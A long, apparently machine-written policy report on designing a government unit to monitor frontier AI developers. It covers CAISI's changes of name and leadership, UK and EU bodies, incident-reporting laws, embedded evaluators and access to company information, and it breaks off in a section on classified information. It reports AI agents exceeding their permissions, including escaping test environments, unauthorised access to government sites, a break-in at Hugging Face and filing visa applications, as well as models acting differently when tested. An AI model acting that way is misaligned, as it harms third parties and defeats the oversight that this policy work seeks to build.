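The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and put it inside NIST. Elizabeth Kelly, a former White House economic adviser, became its first director in early 2024. Its job was to test advanced models and write guidance on safety. Congress had not passed a law creating it, and companies took part voluntarily.

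Kelly left in February 2025, soon after Trump returned to office. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Under its new mandate, CAISI was to be industry's main contact in government for testing and to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It was also to assess foreign systems and guard against foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome.

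The new mandate brought CAISI closer to being a monitoring unit by asking it to compare countries. It also gave CAISI a reason to favour American companies, since the same staff would measure those companies and represent their interests abroad.

CAISI got its third name in autumn 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The name uses the vocabulary set by the White House's executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Calls AI "A Very Bad and Inaccurate Name"* (2026), the order directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their documents, except in statutory ones. If Congress had written the center's previous name into law, it would therefore have been harder to change.

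CAISI's leadership changes in 2026 mattered more than its change of name. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. Chris Fall, who had worked at the Energy Department in Trump's first term, took over the same month and resigned after three months. Commerce confirmed his departure without giving a reason. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, then became acting director as well, and in November CAISI still had no permanent head. It had three leaders in about four months, one of them part-time, in a year when new models were better at hacking than forecast.

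On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official said that coordination problems with Commerce had made the move necessary. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI six months earlier, so the White House had apparently been helping to run it since about April.

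The Associated Press described a looser arrangement in November. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, said CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts may describe the same change at different stages. Both rely on unnamed sources, and neither includes a case of the White House altering a finding.

An informal reporting line makes it harder for Congress to tell who is responsible for a decision. If an order moves CAISI to the White House, Congress knows whom to question when a report changes. But if Commerce remains in charge on paper while another office gives the instructions, each can say that the other made the decision.

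CAISI had also stopped publishing its evaluations. In August, members of Congress began asking why. The halt came before the reported move to the White House, so the move can't be the whole explanation. A missing director, staff departures or companies' demands for confidentiality might also account for it. Outsiders can't check CAISI's newer work as they could its published comparison of DeepSeek V4 with American models.

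Still, on 28 October Scale AI, a company that prepares data and tests for AI developers, published a chemistry benchmark called DualChem through a partnership with CAISI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the benchmark should help government agencies judge the risk of models in chemistry. But a test that others can run is a poor substitute for CAISI's own results, from which an official can learn which models are dangerous.

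The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI. It said in a statement that Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force, had asked his science and technology advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership.

On 25 November the White House announced that it would put its cyber policy and operations teams under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. The CAISI staff were to report to Cairncross and one other official, so the plan could change their reporting line again, although the article doesn't mention CAISI.

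### Is the Super Intelligence Force a standing unit?

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, who oversees the American intelligence agencies as Director of National Intelligence, heads the group. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), which calls it a task force.

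Clayton said the Force had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's proper role. Counted from the announcement, that deadline is 1 February 2027. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* cites the Wall Street Journal's account of the charter, which says the Force will also review how companies report breaches and hacks to the government and recommend ways to strengthen the response under existing powers.

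The charter also proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The Force's remit covers biosecurity and risks to finance, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and water. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members.

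Trump's Super Intelligence Force has a report deadline and four leaders who all have other full-time jobs, as is typical of a temporary task force. Nobody has announced a staff of analysts to run tests or compare developers between meetings. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, points out that the Force has no statutory authority, so this president or the next could end it with little formality.

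The Force does have some continuing work. Kupor said in an October interview that it was considering how the government could independently verify companies' safety claims. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* summarises the interview, in which he suggested that outside auditors might report to company boards while officials kept the ability to check compliance.

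On 3 December, members of the Force met six companies that had signed the administration's voluntary AI accord in September. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company promised to set up its own team to check the safety of its models, and to engage an outside auditor, before the end of December. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. The Force is therefore following up on promises as well as writing a report, and the follow-up could continue after the report is finished.

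Democrats in Congress doubt it will be enough. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that it lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Representative Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce real protections or just public relations.

It makes more sense for a monitoring unit to report to the Force than for the Force to replace it. The Force's members can order agencies to act, and a warning about a dangerous model would reach intelligence, defence and consumer protection at the same meeting. But someone would still have to do the testing behind the warning. If the Force disbands in February, the unit will need another body to report to.

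### London and Brussels

UK AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It began in 2023 as a taskforce under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who reported to both the prime minister and the technology secretary. This gave the new team quick access to the top of government while a ministry handled its hiring and contracts. UK AISI can also share its findings with cyber specialists through its link with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, without becoming an intelligence body.

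Like CAISI, UK AISI has no statute of its own, and ministers can redirect it. In February 2025 they changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had said in November 2024 that a future law would make it an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but don't run from day to day. It has so far remained in the department. British civil servants have some protection, because the law requires most of them to win their posts on merit and a new minister can't replace them all. That probably makes UK AISI steadier than CAISI, although ministers still set its budget and priorities.

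The EU AI Office sits inside the European Commission, in the department that handles digital policy. The Commission set it up by a decision in January 2024, and the AI Act that followed refers to it throughout, so its duties have a firmer legal basis than those of CAISI or UK AISI. But the Act gives the Commission the powers to investigate and fine, and the Commission entrusts the work to the Office. The Office's director therefore needs the support of her superiors to act against a developer.

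The Commission's digital department also promotes European AI, and the Commission negotiates trade with the United States, home of most of the companies that the Office supervises. A finding against an American developer could come during a trade dispute. The scientific panel's right to send alerts on its own initiative helps because the Commission has to record a decision on each alert, even if the timing is awkward.

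Companies have reason to be careful about what they tell the EU AI Office, because the European Commission can fine them for violations the information reveals. UK AISI can't fine companies, so it is the better model for a unit that depends on voluntary disclosure. The Commission's arrangement is more relevant to a unit with legal rights to information. Its main weakness is that it depends heavily on the Commission's political leaders.

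### Proposals for new bodies

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, recommended a Technology Competitiveness Council in its 2021 final report. The vice president would chair the council, which would coordinate security, economic and science policy and give AI a senior forum near the president. Critics objected to industry's influence on the commission, because its chairman was Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. A practical objection to the council is that cabinet members who meet occasionally can settle disputes but can't compare models, and the Super Intelligence Force has a similar weakness.

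Senators Michael Bennet, Todd Young and Mark Warner proposed an Office of Global Competition Analysis in 2023. It would use classified and commercial information to assess how the United States compares with other countries in important technologies, including AI. Such an office would be much closer to a net assessment, and its analysts could combine evidence that separate departments hold. A sceptic could reply that the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department already do some of this, and that another office would add coordination work. The office would also compare countries, so a minister couldn't learn from it which company leads or which model recently became dangerous unless its founders widened the mandate.

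In 2026 OpenAI proposed expanding CAISI without giving it power over model releases. By August the company had asked policymakers for more money and support for the centre. This plan would serve OpenAI's interests by giving it a competent government contact that couldn't delay a launch. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on civil rights and technology, questions what government testers are for if the largest companies are also being encouraged to set up their own evaluations or hire outside firms.

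Gottheimer, who starts from the opposite position to OpenAI's, introduced the American AI Security Act with the Republican Mike Lawler on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers to give the NSA their most powerful models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate a model, with a possible extension of 30 more. A developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, unless the government missed its deadline.

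The bill would give reviewers clearances and legal force, but it would also make the NSA a regulator in practice. Instead of just reporting that a model is 32% likely to be dangerous, as an adviser could, the NSA would have to decide whether to hold the model back, and the company would dispute the percentage. A government that didn't want to delay releases could also understaff the reviews and let the 60-day deadline pass. Trump's executive order of 2 June instead provides for voluntary access and expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

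OpenAI's design is right for a monitoring unit, which should advise and leave decisions to others. Gottheimer objects that somebody in government should be able to stop a dangerous release. This is a reason to have a regulator that receives the unit's alerts, but the unit itself doesn't need that power.

The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, has proposed an independent clearinghouse that would collect information and pass it to those who need it. Caroline Siegel Singh of the federation told the Associated Press that she hopes nonpartisan or bipartisan experts will shape policy in the public's interest. Independence would help a clearinghouse treat rival companies evenly and survive a change of president. Gottheimer argues, though, that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His objection is weaker for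 a body that mainly shares information, but it would still struggle to include a secret report of a model theft.

### What the Pentagon's test office shows about a law

In 1983 Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees tests of whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. Members had worried that the armed services were too lenient with their own programmes.

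The law protects the director in several ways. The president appoints him with the Senate's consent and must give Congress the reasons for removing him. The director reports to the Secretary of Defense without going through the officials who buy weapons, and he sends Congress a report every year. A major weapon normally can't go into full production until he has reported on its tests. The law also requires that he have enough professional staff, but it doesn't specify a number.

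Hegseth used that gap in 2025, when he cut about three-quarters of the office's authorised civilian posts. He couldn't abolish the director's post or the annual report, because the law requires both. The Office of Net Assessment, which had no statute, disappeared for seven months. The office he cut kept its duties but has far fewer people to carry them out, and an evaluator who can't attend a test has to rely more on what the programme's own officials tell her.

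A law for an AI unit should therefore set a minimum staff size and a separate budget line, and require notice to Congress some weeks before any large cut. Congress and the president could still override these protections together, as they should be able to, but a minister could not shrink the unit quietly.

### Fixed terms, two readers and a duty to publish

In the United States, a fixed term gives a director only limited protection against being fired for reporting bad news. Erika McEntarfer, who ran the Bureau of Labor Statistics, was in the second year of a four-year term when Trump fired her in August 2025, hours after the bureau published weak employment figures. The law set the length of her term but did not limit the reasons for ending it. The law creating an AI monitoring unit could allow its director to be removed only for misconduct or incapacity, though the courts might not uphold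 that limit for an official in the executive branch. Even an unenforceable limit would require the president to give a reason in public.

A finding is harder to suppress if the unit reports to both the executive and the legislature. This works best if both receive the same text on the same day, with secrets in an annex for people with clearance. If the executive gets the report first and the legislature gets it only after a review, officials can use the review to soften it.

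Congress would also have to decide who receives the report. Gottheimer's bill went to two committees. Lau and colleagues write that by October Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become House speaker in January 2027, had declined to rule out a special panel on AI, but that incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction. A new cross-party AI caucus plans to act as a rapid-response body when systems fail. It could discuss an unclassified alert, but it has no subpoena power of its own, so a committee should remain the formal recipient.

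If the unit reports to both the executive branch and Congress, officials may tell it less. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November and have promised to investigate AI companies and the administration, so a report that embarrasses the president will be useful to them. The unit can reduce this problem by reporting on a fixed schedule, which makes it harder to accuse the unit of timing a finding to suit one party.

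A duty to publish is the cheapest of these safeguards and the easiest for outsiders to enforce, because anyone can see a missed deadline. The duty has to be specific, since a rule to publish "where appropriate" would probably not have prevented CAISI's silence in 2026. The Pentagon test office keeps some details for a controlled edition of its annual report that the public can't read. A better rule would require a summary of every evaluation within, say, 60 days, or a public note that the evaluation exists and why its result is secret.

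Applied to what happened to CAISI, the safeguards have different strengths:

| What happened to CAISI | Rule that would have made it harder | How a government could get round the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A minister changed its name and mandate | A law that states both | Leave the unwanted duties without staff |
| A director lost his job within days | A fixed term, with limited grounds for removal | Find a pretext, or press the director to resign |
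| It went months without a permanent director | A law that makes a career deputy the acting head | Replace the deputy first |
| It stopped publishing evaluations | A publication deadline | Run fewer evaluations, or classify them |
| Staff began reporting informally to the White House | Written instructions, with copies to Congress | Give the instructions by telephone |

A government can get around every one of these rules, so a founder should combine them and give priority to those that make interference visible. A president who fires a director faces a political backlash if people notice, but very little if the unit had already stopped publishing and nobody knows what it was about to report.

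Passing such a law would be difficult even in the new Congress. The Democrats have 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and their majorities in both chambers fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. They would need Republican votes, and probably Trump's signature. The unit's supporters might do better to use a must-pass bill to give it a publication deadline and the right to write directly to the president's staff, and leave a full charter for later.

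### Sending people to the White House without moving the unit

The White House has a fair complaint that CAISI was too far from its decisions. Liaison officers from the unit could fix that while the testers stay at NIST, where companies and scientists trust them. Two or three would work in the White House and another at the NSA, explaining findings, answering questions and bringing back requests.

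This is close to what the administration reportedly planned in October, except that the three CAISI officials were to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A liaison officer would instead report to the unit's director, who would sign the findings and decide when they were ready. White House staff could ask for a test, dispute its result or attach a note of disagreement, but they couldn't edit the report before anyone else had seen it.

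## What can it find out from developers, and by what right?

Developers hold most of the information a unit needs. The unit can get it through five routes: public sources, voluntary agreements, legal duties, evaluators who work inside the company, and whistleblowers. The table is a rough guide to what each route could supply in late 2026.

| Information | Public sources | Voluntary agreement | Legal duty | Evaluators inside | Whistleblowers |
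|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models before release | Announcements and rumours | Main American route | Weak until the model is on sale | Selected models | That the model exists |
| Versions without safeguards | Open-weight models only | Main American route | EU may demand access | Possible | Unlikely |
| Internal deployment | What the company publishes | Little | Risk summaries in California | Best route | Useful |
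| Training compute (computing power used for training) | Outside estimates | If the company offers it | EU documentation | Possible, but sensitive | Possible |
| Pace of automated AI research | What the company publishes | Little | Almost none | Best route | Useful |
| Security | Policies and known breaches | Some | Mostly policies | Partial | Useful |
| Incidents | Company posts and victims | Voluntary notices | Serious cases only | Good | Useful if the company stays silent |

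A monitoring unit should first ask each company for a plain list of its models, which no American law requires the company to provide.

### Agreements that a company can leave

CAISI signed its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. The agreements allow the government to test models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. They also cover research on capabilities and security.

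OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements in 2024, when CAISI was still the AI Safety Institute. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the parties have since renegotiated them to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations by May isn't broken down by company, so outsiders can't tell whether CAISI knows one developer's models much better than another's.

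A company that refuses to take part faces no legal penalty. CAISI can still test the model after release, as any customer could, but it loses the weeks of warning and has to test with the safeguards in place. The public might never learn of the refusal. A unit could discourage refusals by publishing, for each major release, whether the developer gave it access beforehand.

Companies may also sign because they fear stricter oversight. Axios notes that the May announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering clearance of new models before release. Two later federal schemes kept participation voluntary. One, from June, gives the government up to 30 days of early access. The other is a framework for testing models' hacking abilities. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finished this framework weeks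 after AI agents had breached several companies.

Voluntary access can also stop for reasons unrelated to the tester. The Trump administration asked American developers not to give UK AISI their new models before release, and later dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report cited in Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic had not commented. If the report is right, a foreign government could cut off UK AISI's best source of information just by asking developers, and British ministers had no legal means to restore it.

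### What Brussels can demand

The European Commission has real powers over companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU. The AI Act sets out roughly this sequence:

1. The AI Office may begin with a "structured dialogue", an informal discussion of what it needs.
2. Under Article 91, the Commission may demand the technical documentation that the Act makes companies keep, which includes the computing power used in training. It may also demand any other information it needs to judge whether the company is complying. The demand has to give its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines.
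3. Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself, after consulting the board of member states. It may do this if the documents were not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a qualified alert. The Commission can ask for access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the work.
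4. Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a company that refuses the documents, gives misleading answers or denies access to the model.

The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026. The ceiling is

maximum fine = the larger of 3% of worldwide annual turnover and €15 million

A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million for withholding documents. The ceiling is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. The same ceilings apply to breaking the Act's other rules on these models, so a company can't lower its maximum fine by hiding the evidence.

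In the autumn, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped their test environments. These questions appear to be its first binding requests for information.

A monitoring unit would still find these powers awkward to use. The Commission may request information to enforce the Act, but finding out which developer is ahead is not part of checking compliance. The Act also applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market, so a model that a company uses only for its own research may fall outside it, even if it is the most capable in the world.

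Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act gives companies that follow it two days to send a first report if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for most other serious harm.

### American states set their own deadlines

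Congress has passed no general law requiring AI developers to report incidents, so states have written their own. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are similar in design but differ in how quickly developers must report.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Who reports incidents | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Large frontier developers, with revenue above $500 million |
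| What they report | Critical safety incidents, mostly involving death, injury or catastrophic risk | Critical safety incidents |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| How fast | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

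If a developer discovers an incident on 1 March, it should report it to New York by 4 March and to California by 16 March. Illinois's SB 315 would add a third state's rules. A federal unit receives none of these reports automatically, although California's emergency office may pass its reports on to the federal government.

California also collects information that a monitoring unit would value. Developers with revenue above $500 million must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The state learns what a company thinks of its own risks, but not how much research the company's models are doing.

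The states define an incident more narrowly than the word suggests. According to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, an IFP report by Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose July's break-in at Hugging Face, which involved a model in internal use. California has since sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents, but it is a very slow way to find out what the company's models did.

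In January 2024 the Biden administration began requiring developers to report safety test results under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over industry (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). That September the government proposed a rule to make such reporting permanent, but never finalised it. A later president could still use the Act to require reporting again.

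Fist and colleagues list several bills that would give the federal government more information from developers. The FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June, would extend reporting to internal models that have shown they can substantially speed up AI research without being prompted to do so.

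On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused government systems, the Trump administration's Super Intelligence Force told companies that reporting incidents is "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, point out that the statement named no penalty or means of enforcement. Eight days later Jay Clayton, who heads the Force, still described mandatory reporting as something it was considering, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. A company that annoys the White House may suffer in other ways, but a unit can't plan its work around a reporting duty that has no deadline.

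### Australia waited 84 days

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website connected with Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government 84 days later, on 10 September. No AI incident law had set a deadline for this notice. New York's deadline for reporting AI incidents is 72 hours.

But a 72-hour rule wouldn't necessarily have shortened the delay by 81 days. Deadlines like New York's start when the company learns of an incident, while the 84 days are counted from the access. If OpenAI spent most of that time unaware of what its agent had done, a reporting duty alone would have changed little.

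Curi and colleagues report that an Anthropic model submitted a visa application through a public form on the State Department website in May, and 19 more in August. The department processed none of them. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, roughly four months after the May application, and told the department on 8 October, about two weeks later. A 72-hour deadline running from discovery would have shortened only the two-week delay.

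A law needs to require companies to search their agents' records as well as report what they find. Otherwise a company could avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. The law could, for example, give companies a fixed number of days to check every run in which an agent had internet access.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to doing this. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same on 12 September, and later that month the companies that signed the White House accord agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

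Outside testers had usually received a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough. Some of the worst dangers may arise while a company is using the model internally, long before release. Many dangers depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place the model runs. And a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo stands to gain from embedded evaluation, since its business is evaluating models and it has since taken on such work at OpenAI. But the July break-in happened during development, which supports Apollo's argument.

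Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outsiders access. In October it gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, company computers, office space and roughly the access its own risk-assessment teams have. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

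Anthropic gives other evaluators less access than METR, which has the highest of three levels. Evaluators at the lowest level, currently including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, investigate a narrow question and need permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions.

OpenAI named four evaluators in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The agreements with Apollo and Transluce are more restrictive than METR's with Anthropic:

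| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks |
| Access | Like that of internal risk staff | Selected models, some unreleased, with training data and flagged behaviour | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only |
| Limits | No customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture | OpenAI can withhold information and chooses which staff they interview | OpenAI approves the team and decides on requests for more access |
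| Publication | Findings, with narrow redactions | Findings, and an account of the limits | Findings on released models only, with redactions |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI, but its main complaints about Transluce match the terms that Transluce published.

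Transluce did win some useful protections. It will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it takes no payment from OpenAI. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report. A monitoring unit should ask for a copy of that version, because it will include results for internal-only models, which Transluce can't publish and the unit can't get elsewhere.

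Even generous access may not be enough if evaluators have little time. When METR and another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face break-in, their three researchers had six days on site, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement than people.

The evaluators' independence is also in question. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture run a business group together, and that a group of evaluators has argued against this kind of tie in an open letter. A firm that hopes to sell more Claude projects has a reason to write a mild report even if its staff find serious problems.

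For a unit that compares developers, the larger difficulty is that evaluators work under different terms. If METR reported six serious weaknesses at Anthropic and Transluce reported two at OpenAI, Anthropic might be less safe, or METR might have seen more. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute the safety claims a developer makes. The unit could make the results more comparable by asking every company to make the same claim, such as "our monitoring covers all internal use of our strongest model", and to have evaluators test it.

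The timing of disclosure may also be a problem. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants evaluators to give it time to fix what they find before they publish. That is sensible for a software flaw that criminals could exploit, but a government unit should receive the finding when the company does, because other companies may have the same flaw.

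Fist and colleagues would avoid the middlemen by placing CAISI's own staff inside the companies. A government analyst who spent a month at each of five developers could compare them in a way that no single evaluator can. The companies would probably resist, and analysts who stay too long at one company may begin to adopt its views. Rotating them regularly would help them compare developers and remain independent.

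### Employees who speak up

Sometimes only an employee will reveal that a company has broken its own rules. SB 53 protects staff who report what they reasonably believe to be a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill from May 2025, would strengthen protection for people who report security vulnerabilities or dangers to public safety.

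The boundary between whistleblowing and ordinary contact with evaluators is already causing disputes. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of them wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

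Outsiders can't settle who is right. But an evaluator will learn less from employees who are frightened, so an access agreement should state which conversations are allowed and forbid the developer from punishing employees for them. A unit also needs its own secure channel for employees' reports. It should treat those reports as leads to check, because an employee may have a grievance, or may see one team's work and misunderstand the rest.

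### How fast is AI research automating itself?

The pace of automated AI research is the hardest item in the opening table to get by any legal route, and it may matter most for warning time. If AI systems take over more of the work of building their successors, a developer's lead could grow quickly, and outsiders would not see it until the next release.

The public evidence is mixed. Fist and colleagues cite an experiment in which Anthropic's models worked for several days on an open problem in AI safety and improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers in a similar time. In METR's simple forecast, AI does over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. But as of August, Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent speed-up in AI progress. One experiment on one problem is weak evidence about a whole company, and an acceleration in research would show up in a general index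 only after it had produced better models.

Fist and colleagues propose that companies publish several kinds of information:

- how well their internal models do on long and untidy tasks, and how much better those models are than the ones on sale;
- how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI and how much to those designed by people;
- what tasks they delegate to AI, and how often people review or correct the work;
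- how they manage the risks, and what incidents have occurred;
- the documents that describe how they want their models to behave.

A made-up example shows why a unit would want some of these figures together. Suppose AI designs 10% of a company's experiments, measured by computing power, and people review 80% of those. The share that AI designs and nobody reviews is 10% × 20% = 2%. Six months later, AI designs 50% and people review 30% of those, so the unreviewed share is 50% × 70% = 35%. An analyst who saw only the share designed by AI would see a fivefold increase and miss that the unreviewed share had grown more than 17-fold.

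IFP wants legal duties for risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents on model behaviour. It would not require companies by law to publish the rest, but hopes that staff pressure and industry bodies will lead them to do so. On trade secrets, it argues that leading companies probably know the general technical facts already, and that the public interest in company-level figures outweighs the commercial harm.

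If that second claim is right, it is odd to rely on companies to volunteer company-level figures. Companies used to publish more. OpenAI described GPT-3's design and training in detail in 2020 but withheld such details for GPT-4 in 2023, and competition has grown since. Requiring companies to give a government unit four or five numbers in confidence each quarter would burden them much less than making them publish the numbers, and would supply most of what the unit needs.

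DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed a framework that would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. The terms in any such rule are hard to define. If an engineer suggests an experiment and a model plans, runs and analyses it, one company may call the experiment human-designed and another may call it AI-designed. The unit would have to write the definitions itself and test them with a few companies first.

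### Should access be compulsory?

Compulsory access costs developers time and exposes their secrets. One incident could mean reports to Brussels, Sacramento, Albany and Washington, each on a different form with a different deadline. A large developer can afford the lawyers, and California and New York mostly spare smaller ones. The risk of leaks is more serious. Suppose five government offices each hold a description of a company's next model, and each has a 2% chance of losing it in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is

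1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 10%

compared with 2% for a single office. The percentages are invented, but every additional copy adds to the risk, whether the company supplied it willingly or not. This argues for collecting less, sending it to one place, and inspecting the most sensitive material on the company's own computers, as METR does at Anthropic. How the unit should protect what it does hold is a separate problem.

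Fear of fines can also make companies more guarded, and CAISI probably learns things by talking with engineers that no statute would have required companies to disclose.

A unit that relies on developers' consent may lose access when it matters most. A developer has the strongest reason to refuse when it has found something alarming in a model it is about to sell. The most careful companies will also tend to cooperate first, so the unit will know least about the less careful ones. OpenAI promised "employee-level" access but retreated to a set of limited pilots about two months later, and nobody outside the company could hold it to the promise.

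On balance, the law should guarantee a small amount of information and leave deeper cooperation to agreements. It could require developers to report the existence of each frontier model, the computing power used to train it, a few figures on its internal use, and incidents within 72 hours of discovery. Access to models without safeguards, conversations with engineers and joint experiments work only if skilled people on both sides want the test to work. A company ordered to provide them can comply while making the result nearly useless. If an agreement collapses, the unit would still know that the model exists and roughly how large it is, and could warn the minister that nobody independent has tested it.

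## How should it handle classified information and companies' secrets?

An analyst who compares developers handles both the government's classified information and companies' confidential business information. Disclosing classified information could harm national security, so the government restricts it to people who have a clearance and need it for their work. It includes intelligence reports on foreign laboratories and the weapons knowledge behind some biology tests. Confidential business information includes an unannounced model's scores, training methods, and weights, which are the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy.

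American law treats the two very differently:

| | Classified information | Confidential business information |
|---|---|---|
| Who may see it | People with a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know | Officials whose work requires it, on the terms the company agreed or a law sets |
| Main rule | Executive Order 13526 | Trade Secrets Act |
| Longest prison term for an official who leaks it | 10 years per count under the Espionage Act, more in grave cases | 1 year, plus dismissal |
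| Who can lift the secrecy | The agency that classified it | The company, or a law |

### What officials may read and repeat

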